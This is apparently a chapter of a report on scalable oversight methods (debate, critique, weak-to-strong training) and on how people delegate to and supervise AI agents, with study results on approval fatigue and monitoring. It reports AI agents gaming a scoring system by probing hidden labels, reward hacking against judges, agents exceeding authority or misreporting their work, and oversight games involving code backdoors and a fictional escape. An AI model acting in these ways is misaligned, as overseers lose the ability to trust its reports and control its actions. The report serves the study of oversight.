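Debate is the best known of these methods. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018:

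1. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question.
2. Each points out errors in the other's case, usually over several rounds.
3. A weaker judge, either a person or an AI model, picks a winner.
4. If developers are using the debate for training, they reward the winner.

Researchers hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose in a debate, so that a judge who couldn't answer the question could still see which side has been caught lying. The usual baseline is "consultancy", in which a single AI system argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time.

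Early results depended on what the judge could see. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people about stories that only the debating models had read. These judges answered 88% of the questions correctly with debate, compared with 60% without help. The models' advantage was access, since the judges could have answered if they had read the stories. When other researchers gave AI judges all the information, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in one of the early experiments, many people answered incorrectly under consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one adviser, because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

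In assisted critique, one AI system lists flaws in another's work, and a person reads the list before judging the work. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2022 that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had AI-written critiques than when they didn't. The people could read the texts themselves, so the gap in ability between them and the system was small. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues trained a model to find bugs in AI-written code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported some that didn't exist.

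Weak-to-strong training doesn't try to improve the supervisor's judgement. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues trained a weak model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much stronger model on those labels. The supervisor was about as capable as GPT-2 and the student about as capable as GPT-4, a gap of several years of progress. Two baselines show how well the student does: the supervisor's own accuracy, and the "ceiling" the student reaches when it trains on correct answers. The score is:

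gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between supervisor and ceiling. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the original result as recovering a substantial fraction of that gap, which is surprising for a student trained only to copy its supervisor.

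A likely reason is that a strong model already has most of the ability and needs the labels mainly to learn which task its trainers want it to do. The model may ignore a supervisor's scattered mistakes because it can't find a pattern in them, but it can learn mistakes that do follow a pattern. For example, a supervisor who always mistakes confident writing for accurate writing would teach the model to do the same.

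### How success changes with the gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models of different strengths play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat oversight. In debate, a judge must pick the true side. In Mafia, five villagers must find a hidden enemy. In the code game, an inspector must spot a deliberate backdoor in a program. In the wargame, a monitor must stop an AI system from escaping a fictional company.

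They rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's score − overseer's score) / 400))

When the scores are equal, the overseer wins half the time. It wins 24% of the time when it is 200 points behind and 9% when it is 400 points behind.

Engels and colleagues measured models' general ability by their ratings on the website Chatbot Arena, separately from their scores in each game. In debate, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters were hardly any better at misleading them. In the code game, extra ability helped the attacker more than the inspector. Stronger attackers mostly wrote more backdoors that worked, rather than ones that were harder to spot. How well a weak overseer copes therefore depends on the task as well as the gap in ability.

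Engels and colleagues also studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. The chain works only if every step does. Suppose that overseeing is easier than evading oversight, so that an overseer has an even chance against an opponent 400 points above it in general ability. It needs to oversee a system 800 points above it. With this made-up example, their formula gives:

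| Number of steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Nested oversight divides supervision into small steps, which are easier, but each step adds another chance to fail. In the four real games, with a gap of 400 points, its estimated success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the code game and 9.4% for the wargame. The debate figure makes the method look more effective than it is, because a judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time.

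The exact percentages are dated, since they come from models available in early 2025. They also come from games in which the models played a part and failure was harmless. But success fell further as the gaps grew, and even the best rate would be alarming for a system that could do serious harm.

### Debate and critique in 2026

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with human judges who had no expertise in the subject. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about little-known science and technology. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic, so the debate had to change some minds. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. With a single AI adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

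The improvement is real but small in absolute terms. Of the 92 judges, 53 were correct, compared with an average of 46 if they had tossed coins. Some judges may have given up a false belief without recognising the true one. Accuracy rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when Carro and colleagues combined judgements in small groups and gave confident judges more weight.

Debate helped AI judges less reliably than human judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, a drop that may have been due to chance. If debate works mainly for human judges, it will take a lot of human attention.

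*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain why AI judges vary. In its experiments, weaker models judged stronger models' answers to programming problems and logic puzzles, with nothing hidden from the judge. In one pairing, the stronger model could solve 62.5% of the puzzles and its judge only 12.5%. Compared with letting the stronger model defend its answer unopposed, adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings, mostly because the judge approved fewer wrong answers. It made no clear difference in the other two.

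A critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what it said. In the two failed pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking them. When a critic names an input that makes a program fail, the judge can test the claim. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the first critique, so for this kind of work, assisted critique may provide most of the benefit of debate with fewer rounds of argument. Five pairings are too few to confirm these patterns.

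Debate may be the wrong format for very weak judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has two AI systems work through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this helped the weakest judges by 6.3% on average but made stronger ones slightly worse. A judge who can't follow an argument between experts may still be able to follow how they resolved it, as long as they did so honestly.

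These experiments used debate to judge finished answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a model. Training is harder because a model rewarded for pleasing a judge can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, a failure known as reward hacking. The researchers trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems. The judge, a smaller Gemini model, could solve about 67% of the problems itself. In the baseline, the judge rated each solution without a debate. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, which was rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong.

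Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the judge's ratings kept rising. With a critic, it reached 74.7% and stayed near there. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic. The gain of two percentage points is modest. The stability matters more, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

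In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length over substance. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this, but it also left less room for objections that need explaining.

### Better training from a weak teacher

Some progress on weak-to-strong training has come from delegating the research itself to AI. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to supervise a student with four billion in predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap. Nine Claude agents then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and recovered 97% for about $18,000.

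One of the agents' two leading methods also worked on mathematics and programming, while the other worked on mathematics but not programming. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it made no clear difference. They suspect they applied it badly. The 97% therefore measures how well the agents did on one small, carefully built problem, and doesn't show that people can now train much stronger systems from weak labels.

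The agents also gamed the scoring in ways nobody on the team had predicted. They couldn't see the correct labels, but they could submit answers as often as they liked. By changing one answer and checking whether the score rose, an agent could work out the correct label. On the programming task, some ran the code to find out whether it worked, which bypassed the weak supervisor.

For now, the researchers can understand the agents' ideas, and they spent far less time checking them than they would have spent coming up with them. They check the ideas by testing them, which works because each idea comes with a score and an explanation. The researchers expect that if agents are rewarded only for results, they will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify.

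### Questions with known answers

The main objection to these experiments is that someone already knew the answers in nearly all of them, while oversight of superior machines matters most when no one does. A critic can point to the exact square that is wrong in a puzzle with one correct solution, but may not be able to locate a flaw so precisely in a research plan or a piece of legal advice.

Researchers need known answers to measure whether supervision works. Kenton and colleagues withheld the correct answers from debate training and used them only to measure the results. Without those answers, they would have seen the judge's ratings rise and concluded that the training was going well. Wen and colleagues could likewise test the agents' ideas on new problems.

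This is a good defence of the experiments, but it implies that failures are more informative than successes. If a method can't help a weak judge with puzzles, there is little reason to trust it with research plans. If it does help, that may be because puzzles are short and their mistakes are easy to demonstrate. Elasky and colleagues treat the extension to less clear-cut work as a hypothesis.

Some questions fall between these extremes because their answers arrive later. When the Swedish radiologists read a scan, nobody could be sure whether they had missed a cancer, but many of the missed cancers became apparent over the next two years. Researchers could test debate in the same way on forecasts or predictions about new drugs, although each test would be slow. Formal mathematics is an exception because proof checkers can verify a proof without a long wait.

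A small AI model is a convenient substitute for a human supervisor, but it may not respond like one. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate helped people more clearly than it helped most of the AI judges, so results with AI judges can overstate or understate how much a method would help people.

### Trusting the AI that helps

With all help of this kind, the supervisor relies on another machine. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, had 416 people judge 3,957 items, for example by deciding whether an agent's plan was safe or a model was lying. Groups of three people working without help got 62.5% right, and Anthropic's Sonnet model got 65.3%. The groups and the model made different enough mistakes that someone who always knew which to believe would have got 78.0% right.

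Shi and colleagues then showed people the AI's three likeliest answers, each with a short reason and in random order:

| | Without help | With the AI's answers |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Items that Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, because people did better on the items Sonnet got right. But they caught far fewer of its mistakes, which an overseer is there to catch. Automation bias would produce this pattern, though the researchers didn't design the comparison to establish cause. On unsafe plans, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2%, which is worrying in a task where missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm.

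The form of the AI's help probably matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared ten kinds of assistance for people checking facts. According to Shi and colleagues, people relied on the AI more sensibly when they saw its search results and evidence without its verdict. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people given an answer with a persuasive explanation may always defer to it.

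Replacing the person with a second AI system avoids human biases but loses some independence. Shi and colleagues measured the overlap in mistakes on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (on exactly the same items). The overlap was 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini, and about 0.41 between people and an AI model. A person who is slightly worse than the machine can therefore be a more useful check on it than another machine of equal skill.

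AI systems could also deliberately fail together. Engels and colleagues assumed that debaters compete rather than cooperate to deceive the judge. Kenton and colleagues tested a milder problem by instructing their model to misbehave, and found that the rewards of debate mostly overcame the instructions. This suggests that debate can counteract bad instructions, but a model with a hidden aim might learn to win debates in training while keeping that aim.

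Supervisors are safest relying on help they can check. The plumber could ask a second agent to look for flaws in the first agent's claim for tax relief on her foreign flat. If the second agent quotes a clause limiting the relief to people who live abroad, she can look it up and read it, but she can't check a bare assertion that the claim looks weak.

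## Surveys and records of how people delegate to AI

Most experiments on delegation last minutes, and the researchers choose the tasks. To find out what people hand to AI in their own work and lives, researchers either survey them or study records of what they did. People can explain their reasons in a survey, but they don't always do what they say they would. Researchers can see what people did from records, but they have to guess why.

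### What people say they want to hand over

In 2019, before AI agents were common, Brian Lubars and Chenhao Tan proposed that people's willingness to hand over a task depends on four things: how motivated they are to do it themselves, how difficult it is, how much is at risk, and how much they trust the machine. They surveyed people on 100 tasks. Few respondents wanted AI to have full control, and most preferred to lead with a machine's help. Trust was the factor most closely related to how much people wanted to delegate.

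In 2025 Yijia Shao and colleagues asked about 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations to rate a total of 844 tasks from their own jobs. The workers on balance favoured automating 46% of the tasks. But most often they wanted an equal partnership with the AI, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought technically necessary. The workers may have underestimated the technology, or had reasons to stay involved that the experts weren't asked to consider, such as liking the work.

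Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) extended the question beyond paid work in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*. Between April and July 2026, they surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each person read one scenario from each of nine areas of life and said how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Across all scenarios, 16% of answers were "none", 18% "a little", 26% "a moderate amount", 26% "a lot" and 15% "the entire amount".

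People wanted the most automation for travel and communication, and the least for mental health and emotional support, where 32% of answers favored no automation. Personal finance divided people, with above-average shares wanting either no automation (19%) or complete automation (17%).

Trust in the AI was more strongly linked to how much automation people wanted than anything else Wheeler and colleagues measured. Each extra point of trust, on a five-point scale, went with about half a point more desired automation. In theory, trust shouldn't have mattered much, because the researchers told respondents to assume that the AI could do the whole task. Respondents apparently didn't quite accept that assumption. Those who had already used AI for a task also wanted more of it automated, and those who feared that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted slightly less. Worry about privacy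 made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for the other factors.

People open to some automation also described how they would like the AI to work. In 66% of the usable answers they asked for help or collaboration, and in 48% they wanted the AI to carry out the task. About a quarter contained both requests. One person wanted an agent to find appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Only 9% of the answers explicitly asked for a chance to review, approve or override. Wheeler and colleagues still conclude that people often want AI to do much of the work while they keep the final say. They may be right, because the other respondents may have taken that chance for granted, but those respondents may also not have thought about it.

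These respondents knew more about AI than most people do. Over half used language models every day, and 88% considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI. They were also describing what they would want from imaginary agents, so their answers had no consequences for them.

### The reasons people give

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, and interviewed 53 of them, about work they were already delegating to Claude (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, 2025). They said they used Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half thought they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of it. They handed over tasks that were boring, self-contained, easy to check or of little consequence, and kept most design decisions for themselves. On average, 44% of the work they did with Claude was tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed.

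They also estimated that 27% of that work would not have been done at all without Claude. Only some of it was beyond the person who delegated it, so the figure is not a direct measure of extended reach. An engineer who normally worked on the parts of software that users don't see produced a complex user interface with Claude, and said, "I would not have been able to do it, definitely not on time." Much of the rest was documentation, dashboards and small repairs, which the engineers could have done but had never thought worth the effort. Delegating those jobs spared them some effort but freed no time, since the jobs would otherwise have gone undone, and it gave them more output to check.

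A larger survey asked about benefits. For the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) linked the answers of about 9,700 users to records of their use. The reasons and benefits from the three surveys sort roughly as follows:

| Who answered | Saving attention | Extending reach | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in the 2025 survey by Shao and colleagues, on why they wanted a task automated | More time for valuable work (69%), less repetition | Better quality | Less stress |
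| Anthropic's engineers, on why they delegate | Boring or repetitive work | Unfamiliar areas, larger projects | Less reluctance to start |
| Claude users, on how AI has made them more productive | Speed (86%) | Wider scope (82%), better quality (69%) | Savings on services they would have bought (27%) |

Saving attention comes first in the top row, but the design of that survey made this likely. The workers rated tasks they already did, so they had little opportunity to name anything beyond them. The answer choices also matter. Wheeler and colleagues offered six reasons for wanting a task automated, and only one, help with complicated or difficult activities, was clearly about reach. When Anthropic asked its users about scope as well as speed, nearly as many reported a gain in scope as in speed. The surveys show that both reasons for delegating are common, but not which is more common. A faster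 result could also reflect either reason.

The engineers disagreed about whether to delegate work they didn't understand. Some used Claude mainly for unfamiliar tasks, while others kept to familiar ones, where they could tell whether the result was right. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", and thought it took experience to see the problem. The survey probably overrepresents people with strong views about Claude, because about half of the engineers volunteered after a general invitation. They were also judging their employer's product, and their answers weren't anonymous.

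### What the records show

The most detailed public records of how people use AI agents come from Anthropic, which studied its own product and profits when people trust it with more work. Anthropic's models also did much of the classifying. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the analysis because the conversations are private.

Many of the records concern Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs computer programs. When Anthropic collected the data for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when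 Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

The median turn lasted 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

The comparison of new and experienced users covers only people who signed up since 19 September 2025. A user would have needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 by the time the study came out. Such keen users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start, in which case experience changed them less than it appears to have.

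Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction when the person knew more about the subject. The largest handovers therefore tended to come from people relatively well placed to judge the result, which is somewhat reassuring, although the finding doesn't show whether they did judge it.

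The February study also examined nearly a million individual actions, such as editing a file or sending a message, by agents that other companies had built on Claude. A person seemed to be involved in 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper limits because Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. People seemed to be involved in 87% of actions in the simplest tasks, but only 67% in the most complex.

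How much people delegate also depends on the product they use. The June Economic Index found that a typical conversation producing a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in Claude's chat or office products, but a single prompt in Claude Code. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher. About two thirds of that difference came from people leaving more to Claude on the same kinds of task, and a gap remained when the same model did the work. In ordinary chat, the share of collaborative conversations barely changed, from 52% in November 2025 to 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land.

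People can also act differently from how they say they would. Survey respondents are wary of handing over personal or high-stakes matters, yet Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that more than half of roughly 250,000 Claude conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks. The extent of the conflict depends on what counts as consequential. A request to draft a letter to the tax office could qualify, even if the user rewrites every line before sending it.

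### Approval fatigue

People who must approve every action get tired of it and stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue."

Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission requests they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't show whether they check requests carefully, since a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. In an experiment described in the same article, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

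An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught six that it had let through, so adding human approval to the check would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results in August 2026 to explain why it was making the automated check the default for most individual and team subscribers, so it had a stake in human reviewers doing badly. The testers had little reason to be careful, because they were working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. Programmers might be more alert when working on a system their company depends on. But the decline over a session fits older experiments on vigilance, and the 5% refusal rate would have to rise a lot before human review could be called a safeguard.

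The same users are much more demanding about plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval. Plans come up less often than single commands, and they describe the work at a level where people have opinions about it. Some of those rejections surely reflect preference rather than danger, but they still show that people read plans. The plumber would probably notice if her agent's plan included a claim for a second van she doesn't own, but she might well approve the claim itself if it came up as the 150th request for permission.

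### Neglect or a different way of supervising

Anthropic argues that experienced users still oversee Claude, but in a different way from new users. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude run, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic therefore takes their higher interruption rate, 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, as evidence that they are still paying attention.

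The interpretation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks because the figure counts interruptions per turn, and people who approve everything automatically may give Claude longer turns. Suppose a new user's turns average 10 actions and an experienced user's average 20. The new user, interrupting 5% of turns, would step in once every 200 actions, while the experienced user, interrupting 9%, would step in slightly less often, once every 222. A new user can also refuse a request for approval without interrupting.

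Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. People interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Others interrupted because they already had the help they needed, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task.

Claude also stops on its own to ask for clarification. It did this more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. These questions let a person keep some control without watching the screen. But an agent won't ask if it is confidently wrong, like the overconfident machine in the off-switch game.

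Users lose little by giving up step-by-step approval, since it caught so little in the test. It is still unknown whether something better has replaced it. Researchers could find out by planting errors in long sessions that run without approvals and measuring how many users step in and how soon.

The answer for programmers might not apply to other people. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can run it and see whether it works. Checking other work, such as the tax on the plumber's foreign flat, can take the same expertise as doing it. Anthropic expects that the move away from approvals may be slower or take another form for such work.

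### Lapses people choose and lapses they miss

Researchers have to ask people what they are thinking when they stop checking AI output. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, including students and working professionals, about times they had accepted its output without evaluating it carefully.

Users had often decided not to check the AI's work. They looked less closely when a task mattered little, when they were in a hurry, or when the AI had been right many times before. One described examining the system's work at first, then concluding that it could be left to work unchecked. Another knew he was being careless and blamed a lack of discipline. Huang and colleagues showed with their model that choices like these can be sensible.

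Sometimes people didn't notice that they had stopped. One said that when she was really busy, she might not even realise it. Another found out only when an AI system cited an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it" and made her start verifying things again. It also happened while people were actively replying to an agent. Participants described long exchanges in which they kept answering "yes" or "this did not work, fix this" without thinking about what the agent was doing.

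Twelve people are too few to show how common any of this is, and the interviewers asked specifically about lapses. The interviews also couldn't capture lapses that participants never discovered.

Dissanayake and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it contained a defect that the available checks didn't reveal. People readily spotted the faulty code when it failed visibly. They often missed the hidden defects, and were often highly confident when they did. Some ran only generic checks, and some saw evidence of the defect but misread it. So even people who check the code may be looking for failures that are easy to see.

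Users' complaints suggest what they fail to notice when they delegate to AI agents. *Babysitting AI Agents* collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and identified 4,367 that described an agent handling a task in a way its user hadn't wanted. Some agents exceeded their authority, some misreported what they had done, and some used up time and money without making progress. One user complained that supervising an agent took several times longer than doing the work would have.

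The posts can't show how often agents fail, because people post about what annoys or surprises them. The researchers therefore also showed 73 experienced users concrete examples of failures. These users considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice. Those who had experienced a failure thought it was easier to notice than did those who only found it plausible. They may have learned what to look for. Fewer users had encountered an agent exposing sensitive information than any other failure, but people can report only the failures they noticed. This one may be rare, or users may seldom find out about it.

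### More output than anyone can read

Some people now delegate more work to AI than they could check. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools to track their agents and by monitoring what the agents do, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work".

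Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its own research it delegates. In September, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a set of figures that the company plans to update. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. People were still involved in every area measured.

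This is the least certain of the company's figures. Anthropic derived it from internal messages and other work records, using its own models as raters. A model may overrate another model's contribution, and staff who use Claude to write up their work may leave records that make its part look larger than it was. The definition includes human supervision, but the percentage doesn't measure how close that supervision was.

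According to the same release, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automated monitor screened every action before it took effect, more than a billion in August, and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 that month. A second system looked for problems afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which some 50 a week reached a human. At this scale, staff can't approve each step or watch for a moment to step in, so they depend on monitors to find what they should look at. The published counts don't show how many problems the monitors missed.

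### Habits as well as capability

The rise from under 1% to 26% may be an unreliable measure of how much Claude improved in six months. Gwern (2024) argues in *Useful Outsourcing Is Hard* that how much work people hand to AI depends heavily on whether they have organised their work so that someone else, human or machine, could do it. Busy and wealthy people have always been able to hire assistants, but most still did most things themselves because explaining a task and its background took too long. Some remote-assistant firms make new clients take a short course on how to use an assistant.

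Gwern gave the example of his short essay on why cats bite when people stroke them. He thought the language models of the time could probably have written it with access to his notes, earlier essays and website files. Without that access, they contributed less than 5% of its value. Those models are long out of date, but the point about access also applies to newer ones. Anthropic's engineers made a similar complaint in 2025. One said it was often quicker to do a job himself than to explain to Claude everything he knew about his team's code.

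People at 58 companies that use Claude similarly said, in interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around it. Anthropic has reorganised itself more thoroughly than most, so its 26% reflects that reorganisation as well as the abilities of its models. A company that used the same models but kept its old routines would report a much lower figure.

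Gwern suggests that anyone who finds AI useless for a task ask whether a person working for free could take it over. Suppose a plumber keeps half her receipts in the van and only she knows which job each one belongs to. A free human assistant would have to keep asking her, and so would an AI agent, however capable. If she photographed each receipt and noted the job when she bought something, either could do the sorting, and she would have a record to check it against.
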